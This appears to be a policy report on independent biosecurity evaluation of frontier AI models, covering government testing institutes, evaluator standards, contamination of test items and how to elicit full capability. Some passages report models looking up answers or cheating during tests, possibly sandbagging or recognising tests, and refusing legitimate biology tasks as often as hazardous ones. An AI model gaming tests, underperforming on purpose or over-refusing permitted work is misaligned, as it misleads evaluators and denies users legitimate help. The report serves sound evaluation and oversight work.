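A government institute does not need the developers' money, and it may have information about real attackers that nobody else has. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated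 earlier deals, so all five major American developers were taking part voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

On paper, this is about the best access any outsider has. But CAISI depends on whichever administration is in power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head in April after four days, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Neither the federal government nor the developers have to act on its findings. CAISI seems to have tested the technology in two Anthropic models a few days before the government imposed export controls on them, but to have had little influence on that decision. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI still had no permanent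 head and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this arrangement will politicise the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a stronger position than CAISI. According to an AISI job advertisement, its chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists and machine learning engineers, and assesses both what models can do and whether safeguards work. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding by Transformer's count and about eight times by the Associated Press's. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for it (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Developers' reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Like CAISI, AISI has no direct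 regulatory powers and relies on developers' cooperation.

The same British announcement created an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* says the lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments, which is a different job from evaluating models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million, largely in computing and model credits, compared with £100 million from the government. That funding seems fine for a lab developing vaccines, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if the lab began to evaluate those companies' models.

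Governments also test models together through a network of ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya (NAAIMES, 2026). Membership does not guarantee independent access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that Kenya could access the models only through a joint exercise on AI agents, with no published terms for how long access would last or how to renew it. The paper recommends giving each participant its own access and computing power, on written terms that run for several years. A country that borrows both for one exercise cannot repeat the test in later rounds.

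### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and according to Tech Policy Press, it requires independent assessment in some cases. Signatories can forgo outside evaluators if, for example, they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The shortage of biosecurity evaluators could therefore exempt signatories from independent assessment, depending largely on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop the EU's AI Office held on that question.

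California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. In September 2026 the governor signed two more laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

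Federal testing arrangements are voluntary, and the newest one covers cyber capabilities rather than biology. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests, with government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to selected partners, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later in September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The pledge could cover biology tests, but a company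 could presumably also meet it with an external review of its paperwork.

### The AEF-1 Standard

With little law to rely on, evaluators have written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies each part.

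Under the access clause, the evaluator should have enough access and resources for the job. SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training, to show what someone could do after getting around them. If the developer refuses, SecureBio can still go ahead, but it has to state in its public report that its access was insufficient. That disclosure is honest, but readers who skim the report may miss it and remember only the low score.

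SecureBio sometimes charges for-profit developers for the cost of an assessment and sometimes charges nothing. It discloses which, along with other potential conflicts of interest. It never accepts payment that depends on the results or lets a developer control its research or finances.

Under the clause on analysis, the evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own report. The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. This is reasonable, but companies may define "confidential" broadly. For example, if SecureBio removed the reasoning setting used in the test at a developer's request, the report would still include the score, but nobody could compare it with last year's.

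The disclosure rules partly deal with this. SecureBio reports which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, on which version of the model and for how long. It may withhold hazardous material and protected intellectual property, but it must say if these omissions materially affect its conclusions. Developers may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the conflict-of-interest rules in the AEF-1 standard have many gaps. The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister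 and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father may be an investor in the company, which offers the man a job at four times his salary halfway through the evaluation.

Most of these gaps look fixable. The AI Evaluator Forum could add a waiting period after employment and require donors to declare their holdings. Its open letter on evaluators who work inside companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is already stricter in one respect, because it rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the developers.

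Bak-Coleman's point about future access is much harder to answer. An evaluator that runs a test every quarter needs the developer to let it back in, and it knows this while writing each report. Evaluators can't remove that pressure through their own rules, because the developer controls access. Multi-year access agreements would help, as would a legal duty for developers to admit evaluators.

### The developers' conditions

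The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among the developers that belong to the forum. It presents outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, never a replacement, and lists three uses for it. Outside assessors can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods, apply their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks.

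Blinding works well only when outsiders assess a model with their own methods. An outsider who repeats a developer's test needs the developer's items and marking rules, so the developer has already seen them. When outside biologists design a test for a developer's internal use, the developer has that test too. Both kinds of work are useful, but they allow a company to say truthfully that outsiders were involved in its biology testing when nobody has run a blinded test. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that sufficiently independent staff inside the company could do the open-ended assessments.

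SecureBio routinely requests access to a model version without safety training, whereas the Frontier Model Forum says only that a version with limited safety training may be helpful. The Forum wants assessors to prove that they can protect confidential information before they receive any, and then to receive only the minimum necessary, with training data and weights protected.

The developers' concerns about security are reasonable, because a model that answers every hazardous question is itself hazardous, and a small non-profit is probably easier to break into than a large technology company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests precautions such as company-managed devices, limited sessions, staff vetting and activity logs. It also warns that an assessment loses credibility if the developer has too much control over the evaluator's access, notes or records. Activity logs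 pose a further problem for blinded tests, because a log of everything the evaluator typed contains a copy of the test items. The contract therefore has to protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's, and the parties should agree on these terms before the first round of testing.

The same paper recommends changing evaluators from time to time, since people who work together for years grow friendly. But in a periodic test, a new evaluator brings new items and graders, so the scores may no longer be comparable with earlier ones. If the evaluating organisation instead replaced some of its staff and kept its items, the scores would be more comparable.

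### A calendar or a trigger

An evaluator can test on fixed dates, say once a quarter, or whenever a developer is about to release a model. With fixed dates, the evaluator can book its graders months ahead and give every model the same items in the same week, and no developer can choose a convenient time to be tested. But with quarterly rounds, a model released on a random day waits six or seven weeks on average for its test, and one released just after a round waits up to 13. A developer who knows the dates can time a release to get the longest wait. The delay is especially bad for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall it if the result is alarming.

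Testing before each release closes that gap and produces a result while the developer can still act on it, but the developer then sets the timetable. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers engage assessors at the times most likely to produce meaningful results. That may well be true, but the developers also decide when those times are. A release date can leave the evaluator too little time to do the work properly. Release testing also misses changes between releases. A model can become more useful for biology when it gains access to new software tools or when users find better ways to prompt it, and neither change would trigger a test.

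A third option is to test when capability jumps, whether or not the developer plans a release. This could catch powerful models that a company uses only internally. But someone has to notice the jump first, and the developer holds most of the information that would reveal it, such as the computing power used in training or scores on general benchmarks. That information can also mislead, because extra training on biology could greatly improve a model's biology capabilities while barely changing its general scores. An evaluator working inside the company would have a better chance of noticing the jump.

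The best compromise is probably to run a full round of tests each quarter and a short screening test before each release, with an immediate full test if the screening score jumps. The screening test can detect only large changes, because with 30 items, a model that would average 50% over many such tests will quite often score anywhere from 33% to 67%.

Evaluators with little money also have to decide which models deserve a full test. France's national evaluation institute, in advice summarised by UK AISI, recommends starting with the decision the result should inform. If a model is far below the level at which anyone would restrict it, a full round of testing mostly wastes good test items.

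### The annual item budget

Every round uses up items, because a developer that has run them on its own computers may have kept a copy. Suppose, with invented needs, that an evaluator runs four rounds a year and each uses up 100 items. It needs 400 new ones. Experts have to write more than that, since many will fail review. At VCT's survival rate of 64.4% (322 of about 500 submissions), the evaluator needs:

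400 / 0.644 ≈ 620 submissions a year

The table applies the same survival rate to some other invented plans.

| Plan for one year | New items | Expert submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds of 100 items, all new | 400 | 620 |
| The same, but 30 items in each later round are repeats | 310 | 480 |
| Four new rounds, plus a new 30-item screening test for each of eight releases | 640 | 990 |
| Four evaluators, each with its own four rounds | 1,600 | 2,480 |
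| Four evaluators sharing 300 items, each with 100 private ones | 700 | 1,090 |

Recruiting enough experts may be harder than funding the work. VCT's 68 experts wrote a little over seven questions each. At that rate, 620 submissions would take about 84 virologists every year, and many will not want to do it twice. If writing and reviewing each submission costs $1,000 (an illustrative figure), the annual cost is $620,000, or $1,550 for each usable item. One test in one field would therefore take about 6% of CAISI's $10 million budget, not counting the cost of running models and grading answers.

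The survival rate will probably also fall. An evaluator who discards questions that a web search can answer or that every current model gets right will discard more as models improve. At a survival rate of 40%, the 400 items would require 1,000 submissions.

Four evaluators sharing one item bank would need 620 submissions in total, instead of 2,480 for four separate banks. But the items could then leak from any of the four, and one leak would spoil the test for all of them. If each evaluator had a 5% chance of a leak in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Sharing hazardous items across borders may also raise legal problems, such as export controls.

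A shared question bank also makes the evaluators' results less independent. The Frontier Model Forum notes that confidence grows when several parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. If four evaluators use the same items and some of the answers in the key are wrong, they will all make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears. The last plan in the table avoids the worst of this problem at less than half the cost of working separately. Evaluators can also keep their own questions while sharing what they don't need to hide from one another, such as lists of willing experts, training for question writers and review rules.

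## Keeping test items out of training data

Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's training data contains test items, because most developers keep that data secret. The evaluator therefore has to know how items can leak and block as many of those routes as possible before the first round.

### How items leak

Test items most obviously enter training data through publication, since a test that anyone can download will probably end up among the web pages that developers collect. Developers choose which pages to keep using programs that score each page for quality, and this can make test items more likely to be kept. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, describes an experiment in which four such programs ranked a collection of ordinary web pages with 35 test documents hidden among them. The programs that make training more efficient also tended to rank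 the test documents higher, probably because a good test question looks like a good textbook exercise.

Developers who try to remove test items from training data still miss some. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, all of which is public. The data for the last stage of training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that the Olmo team uses to evaluate the model. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, and the researchers think the copies were probably why.

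Items also spread when people quote them in papers and discuss them in forums. These copies are often reworded, and a filter that matches strings of words will miss the reworded ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 78% of the items in CodeForces, a programming test, had a match with the same content in Olmo 3's training data, although they searched only 1% of the data from the main stage of training. Not all of these matches are leaks, because two people can write much the same problem independently.

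An evaluator may give a developer part of a test so that the company can track a model during training. This is risky because the items are then stored on the developer's own computers, where one careless copy into the wrong folder can add them to the training data.

Running the test can also expose its items to the developer. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every question and may keep it in its logs. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers, sends prompts to developers in this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) draws on 567,319 prompts from the site that the developer Cohere collected through its own service. Those prompts came from ordinary visitors, but a secret biology test would reach the developer by the same route.

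### Agents that look up the answer

An agent that can search the web may find an item's answer during the test, which has the same effect on the score as contamination, even if the training data is clean. CAISI's *Background* reports that Scale AI, a company that also tests models, caught models looking up answers. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, cut their performance by about 15%.

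*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour on six medical benchmarks. On MedCMQA, an older set of exam questions, the main agent's searches turned up the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those right, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which it found pages from exam or data-hosting sites that revealed neither the question nor the answer. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, MedQA.

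The effect on total scores is much less certain. Wang and colleagues put it at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Their agent answered 24.8% of all 149 correctly, and 20.8% of the 77 for which its searches had turned up no suspicious sites. Chance could easily produce that difference. The comparison also assumes that those 77 questions are as hard as the other 72, which looks doubtful. On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions with suspicious search results (88.0%) than on the others (92.8%), perhaps because it searches for longer when a question is difficult.

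CAISI found much lower rates in its own records. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the centre in late 2025, report that models succeeded by looking up the solution in at least 0.3% of runs on a cyber security benchmark and 0.1% on a programming benchmark. The rate evidently depends on how widely people have copied the test.

Web access poses less risk to a secret test with original items, because no page has the answers. But the agent may still type a question into a search engine, which puts it in another company's logs. Blocking the web would prevent this but might make a model look less capable than it is, since a real attacker can search the literature. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which the centre runs coding tests offline but lets models install software and visit approved sites in cyber tests. The centre also uses AI models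 to search the records of each run for cheating, and people review what the models flag. A biology evaluator could reach a similar compromise by giving models an offline copy of the scientific literature.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination is a programming test, SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. For each task, the model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code and must write a fix, which is then tested with hidden checks. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and for a time AI developers routinely reported their scores on it.

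In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives models' exposure to the tasks during training as one of two reasons. The company had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to reproduce parts of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

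OpenAI does not say how many points this added to any model's score, but it reports that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a specific name that the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had the name from a later version of the software.

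The other reason was bad marking. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, and most of these faults made the checks reject correct fixes. The percentage does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI audited only tasks that models struggled with, but about 82 faulty tasks would still be 16% of the 500. Contamination raised scores while bad marking lowered them, and nobody could tell from a score of 80% how much each had affected it. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

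### How much exposure it takes

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added copies of a test of 5,000 mathematics problems to the web text used to train small language models. They varied the number of copies from zero to 3,162. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores rose sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

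This is only mildly reassuring. The models were so small that they could solve almost none of the problems without contamination, so they had to rely on memory. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that a leading model may need far fewer than 100. But extra training on fresh text weakened the effect, and leading models get a great deal of it.

Spiesberger and colleagues got a more worrying result with a larger model, Olmo 3. They trained it on half the items of a test, then scored it on both halves. On some tests, the score rose by about 20% both on the items it had seen and on those it had not. Training on reworded copies sometimes raised scores as much as training on exact ones. The gains mostly did not carry over to other tests of similar skills, so the model seems to have learned how to do that particular test. When they mixed the reworded copies into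 other training data at about the rate they had found in Olmo 3's real data, the score still rose by around 15%.

For an evaluator, this means that a leak of some items can make the unleaked ones easier too.

### Splitting the test

The basic defence is to divide the items into three sets. Public items let outsiders see what the test looks like. Shared items go to developers or other partners under contract. The evaluator keeps the holdout set private. SecureBio keeps holdout sets and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on the other items, since a model that does much better on the shared items may have been trained on them.

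The public set should be small because a model can learn a test's style from a few hundred examples. Evaluators can also make public items harder to collect automatically. OpenAI recommends putting them behind a password, and CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request.

After a few rounds of testing on hosted models, every major developer may have every holdout question in its logs, though not the answers.

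No-retention access is meant to keep test items out of training data. The developer agrees to delete the evaluator's queries and the model's answers as soon as the run is over. The evaluator can't verify the deletion, and the developer has good reason to make exceptions because it needs logs to catch people who misuse its models. A long series of questions about hazardous biology looks like misuse, so an automatic filter may save the conversation and pass it to an employee for review. The agreement should therefore cover the safety team's logs, which a standard promise about customer data may leave out.

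### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long run of random characters, that the evaluator puts in every test file. A developer can search its training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. The string also helps detect leaks, because a model that can recite it has been trained on a document containing it.

Researchers introduced canary strings in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, and the strings have had a poor record since then. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, as several earlier models could. This does not prove that either model trained on the test itself, because blog posts about AI testing contain the same string and other benchmarks have built it into their own strings. An evaluator who wants to trace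 a leak should create a new string.

According to the post, Google deliberately filters by the text of benchmark questions rather than by canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this is stronger because it also catches copies that lack the string. That is a fair point about public tests, but a company can't search for the text of questions it has never seen. For a holdout set, the canary string is about the only filter available, so the best policy is surely to use both.

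Canary strings also don't protect test items stored in query logs. Evaluators leave the string out of prompts because it would reveal to the model that it is being tested, so the logged copies are unmarked. People who quote a question in a forum usually leave the string out too.

### Contracts and withheld answers

SecureBio's terms forbid companies from training on any part of its tests. A ban like this gives honest companies a clear rule and makes deliberate cheating a breach of contract. It should cover reworded copies and query logs as well as the original files. Enforcing the ban is difficult because breaches are hard to detect and harder to prove, and an evaluator that accuses a developer may lose access to its next model. The contract also doesn't bind anyone who gets the items from a third party.

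The evaluator can also make the shared items less useful for training. SecureBio does not give companies the solutions or scoring information for its private tests, even for items outside the holdout set, and it reports only summary statistics. A company that knew which questions its model got wrong would know what to train it on. A company that has the questions and employs biologists can still write its own answers, so withholding the solutions mainly makes cheating more work.

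Summary scores also leak information if a developer can request many of them. If it submits 20 nearly identical versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of answering any of 100 items correctly, the best version will score around 59% and the worst around 41% by luck alone. The developer could then release the best version for good publicity or the worst to look safe. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of runs and record all of them.

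When an evaluator withholds test items, honest developers can't learn from their model's mistakes or tell the evaluator when the answer key is wrong.

### Retired items and unpublished results

An evaluator should eventually assume that an item has leaked and stop counting it. It could, for example, retire any item that a developer has held for a year or that has been run on five hosted models (both numbers are invented). Replacing items is expensive, as the item budget showed, and the evaluator has to keep some of them to compare rounds. Given the findings on Olmo 3, new items in exactly the same style as the old ones may be easier than they should be if the old ones are in the training data, so the evaluator should vary the format as well as the content.

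Test items written from unpublished results, as in CASP, are protected only until those results are published, and few scientists will hold back a good result for years to protect a test. After publication, an agent can find the paper and the next model may train on it. Such items suit a single round, or two if the rounds are close together.

Scientists can also accidentally leak their own unpublished results by pasting them into a chatbot, perhaps to tidy up the wording of a question. This sends the item to the chatbot's developer before it has been used in a test. The evaluator should forbid this in writing or give its writers a model that runs on the evaluator's own computers.

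### Bringing the model to the data

Nearly all of these defences rely on the developer to handle the test items properly after receiving them. The alternative is a sequestered test, in which the model runs on a computer that the evaluator controls and the developer can't see into, so the items never leave the evaluator's control.

NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs and scores, publishing the results by name with a measure of uncertainty. One stated purpose is to allow tests on data "where public distribution is undesired", which can include data on hazardous biology. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the institute will protect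 both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

NIST's *Submission* page for a different programme, which tests software for detecting sabotaged AI models, describes a strict version of such an arrangement. Entrants put their software in a sealed package, and NIST runs it on a virtual machine with no network connection. The package returns one number for each model it examines. Nothing can therefore leak through query logs, and the software cannot search the web.

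AITE opened with three tests, in quantum devices, genomics and public safety, and all of them ask a model to interpret images. The genomics test is image analysis and not a biosecurity test. As NIST (2026) specifies it, the model sees a picture of sequencing data from a small region of the human genome, with a list of the places where that genome supposedly differs from the standard reference. It has to say whether the whole list is correct. There are 10,000 such images, and the score is the average of two error rates:

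C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

P_miss is how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and P_false alarm is how often it rejects a correct one. Tossing a coin would score 0.5. NIST's *AITE Test Results* page lists one example model, which scored 0.56, slightly worse than chance. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Using the same arrangement for biosecurity would be harder. The developer would have to hand over the weights of its best model, which are probably the most valuable thing it owns, and the evaluator would need the hardware to run it. AITE is voluntary and will accept very few outside models in its first phase. An evaluator could instead take its items to a locked-down machine at the developer's offices, but it would have to trust the developer's setup. Government institutes are in the best position to insist on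 a better arrangement, because they can offer secure premises and some already have agreements to test models in classified settings.

### A leak check with invented scores

An evaluator with shared and holdout items can look for a leak by comparing the two scores. Suppose that a model gets 62% on 200 shared items and 51% on 100 holdout items. The gap is 11 points, which looks suspicious. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

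SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.51 × 0.49/100) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about −1 to 23 points. The data are consistent with anything from no leak to a very large one.

With 400 items in each set and the same scores, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 18, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

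A leak is still not the only explanation left, because the shared items may be easier than the holdout items. If the evaluator had divided a single pool of items at random, any difference in difficulty would be due to chance, which the interval already allows for. In practice, the sets often have different histories. For example, the holdout items may be newer, and their writers may have made them harder because models had improved.

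An evaluator can separate the two explanations by running the same comparison on a model trained before the evaluator shared anything. The items can't have been in that model's training data, so its gap reflects only difficulty and chance.

| Invented scores | 400 shared items | 400 holdout items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 62% | 51% | 11 points |
| Model older than the exposure | 45% | 43% | 2 points |

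Subtracting the older model's gap leaves 9 points that difficulty does not explain. If the older model had also shown a gap of 11 points, there would be no sign of a leak.

The subtraction also adds the older model's chance errors to the estimate. If the two models' results on each item were unrelated, the interval for the 9 points would run from about −1 to 19. Usually an item hard for one model is hard for the other, so some of the chance variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the interval would be about 2 to 16. Using several older models makes the estimate of difficulty more precise.

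The older model has to be capable enough to answer some items correctly. If it gets almost nothing right on either set, its gap will be close to zero however much the sets differ. Evaluators should also run the comparison models early, because developers withdraw old models from service. A model with downloadable weights is a safer choice, since the evaluator can keep a copy and run the holdout items on it privately.

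Test items may have leaked even when the gap in scores is small. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a test, scores on some tests rose equally on both halves, so the leak check would have shown no gap for a badly contaminated model. Comparing the model's progress with its progress on another evaluator's test of the same skill can help catch this. If it has gained 20 points on one test and two on the other, evaluators should investigate the difference.

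Contamination normally raises scores, but a developer that would prefer a low score could train its model to refuse the shared items or answer them badly. The model would then do worse on the shared set than on the holdout set, which an evaluator would miss if it looked only for suspiciously high scores.

### When the items are hazardous

A leaked programming test damages only the test, but a leaked biosecurity item can also be an information hazard. If the item enters training data, a model might memorise a hazardous answer and give it to a user, so contamination could increase the capability that the evaluator is trying to measure.

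Some researchers therefore publish almost none of their test items. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 tasks that test whether AI agents refuse the right requests. Of these, 46 conceal a hazard in a request that looks like ordinary research, and the other 61 are legitimate work. Two examples, one of each type, are public, and access to the rest is restricted.

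Outsiders therefore can't check the quality of the items. The main finding of Wintermute and colleagues is that many systems refused legitimate tasks at least as often as tasks with concealed hazards. This may well show that the safeguards react to alarming words and miss real danger. The same result would also occur if some of the hazards were so well hidden, or so debatable, that a competent biologist would have missed them too. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks and reviewed them internally, and readers have to rely on their judgment.

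When test items are secret, outsiders have to take their quality on trust, and experience with programming tests suggests that this is a lot to ask. Three engineers independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but dozens of faulty ones remained. When OpenAI stopped using the test, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit that found about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Schaeffer and colleagues found that widely used scoring software was marking about 30% of a mathematics test's own reference solutions wrong. In each case, people found the faults because they could open the files. Secret biology tests probably have faults too, and far fewer people can notice them.

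A partial remedy is to let a few vetted biologists who did not help write the test examine a random sample of items on the evaluator's premises. The sample can be small. If 30% of the items were faulty, the chance that ten sampled items would all be sound is under 3% (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If reviewers find no faults in 20 items, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all the items are faulty, assuming that the reviewers spot faults when they see them. The evaluator can publish the result without publishing the items. It should keep the group of reviewers small, because each one could leak the items they have read.

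## Running the test so that capability is not hidden

A leak makes a model's score too high, but poor test conditions make it too low. A model that could do the work may fail because a filter blocks the question or because the model refuses to answer. It may also fail because the evaluator used a weak prompt, left out a tool, set the reasoning effort too low or allowed only one attempt. A patient attacker could then get much better results from the model than the evaluator did.

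Most of the steps that keep capability from being hidden are routine, but they need care. The evaluator records the exact model version and settings, keeps them the same throughout the test, and asks the developer for a version without filters or safety training. The evaluator also gives the model the tools the task needs, runs each test item several times, and reads the transcripts, which are the full records of what the model wrote and did.

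### Versions and settings

The same product name can refer to different models. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding product, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. A score reported for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without a date could refer to either version.

The record should also cover the software around the model. NTI's working group counts the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation), the tools and the safeguards as part of the system under test. The evaluator should set all three before the round and not change them until it ends.

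Reasoning effort is the easiest setting to get right. ChatGPT users can choose it with a slider, and an attacker would presumably choose the highest setting, so a test meant to rule out a capability should use it too. If that costs too much, the evaluator can run a sample of items at both the highest setting and a lower one. If the model scores 40% on 50 items at the lower setting and 52% at the highest (invented scores), the lower setting is unsuitable for ruling out a capability.

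A model that can answer a question may still lose the mark if the prompt doesn't specify the format of the answer. The evaluator should try several prompts on practice items, pick the best and keep it unchanged for the real test. Choosing between prompts on the real items would favour whichever scored well by chance. The evaluator should also spend about the same effort on prompts for every model, since spending three weeks on the new model and an afternoon on the old one would by itself produce an apparent improvement.

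Developers know their own models best. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit GPT-5.6 Sol's full capabilities, and SecureBio kept control of the methods. This arrangement seems right, but the evaluator should treat the suggestions as only a starting point, because a developer may prefer a low score.

Whether tools matter depends on the task. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven language model agents and found that they could take first steps in using specialised biology software. A test without that software would miss this ability. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio both with and without Codex, which suggests that agent software adds little on questions about rare knowledge.

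### Repeated attempts

One attempt per task is too few. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% success rate will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Even ten failures in a row do not prove much, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

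The evaluator should report both the average score, which shows how reliable the model is, and the chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one success matters more when the user can easily recognise a good answer, as with a program that either runs or crashes. Someone who gets ten conflicting pieces of laboratory advice, one of them correct, is not much better off if they can't tell which one it is.

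### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts show why a model failed. SecureBio read the transcripts of GPT-5.5's agent tasks and found strong biological reasoning alongside simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. A user could fix the indentation in a minute, so scoring that attempt as zero would understate how useful the model was.

They can also show that a success was not genuine. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. An agent working on biology tasks could also exploit a flaw in the scoring program. The evaluator should therefore decide before the round whether a run that involved cheating counts as a failure, and also publish the score under the other reasonable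 rules.

Models may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, and recent reports give little evidence of how often this happens in biology tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as highly capable in biology, but OpenAI discusses "metagaming" in evaluations separately from its assessment of dangerous capabilities. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives no rate for either behaviour.

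### How to score a refusal

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. On the prompts that SecureBio thinks a model should decline for the general public, refusal rates varied by more than 90 percentage points across models. A ranking that counts refusals as wrong answers therefore partly measures how often models refuse.

*Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a RAND study in which Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, which made their capabilities harder to judge. The researchers did not try to get past the refusals. The most successful model was GLM-5.1, whose weights anyone can download, but this may be because it was the most capable or only because it refused the least.

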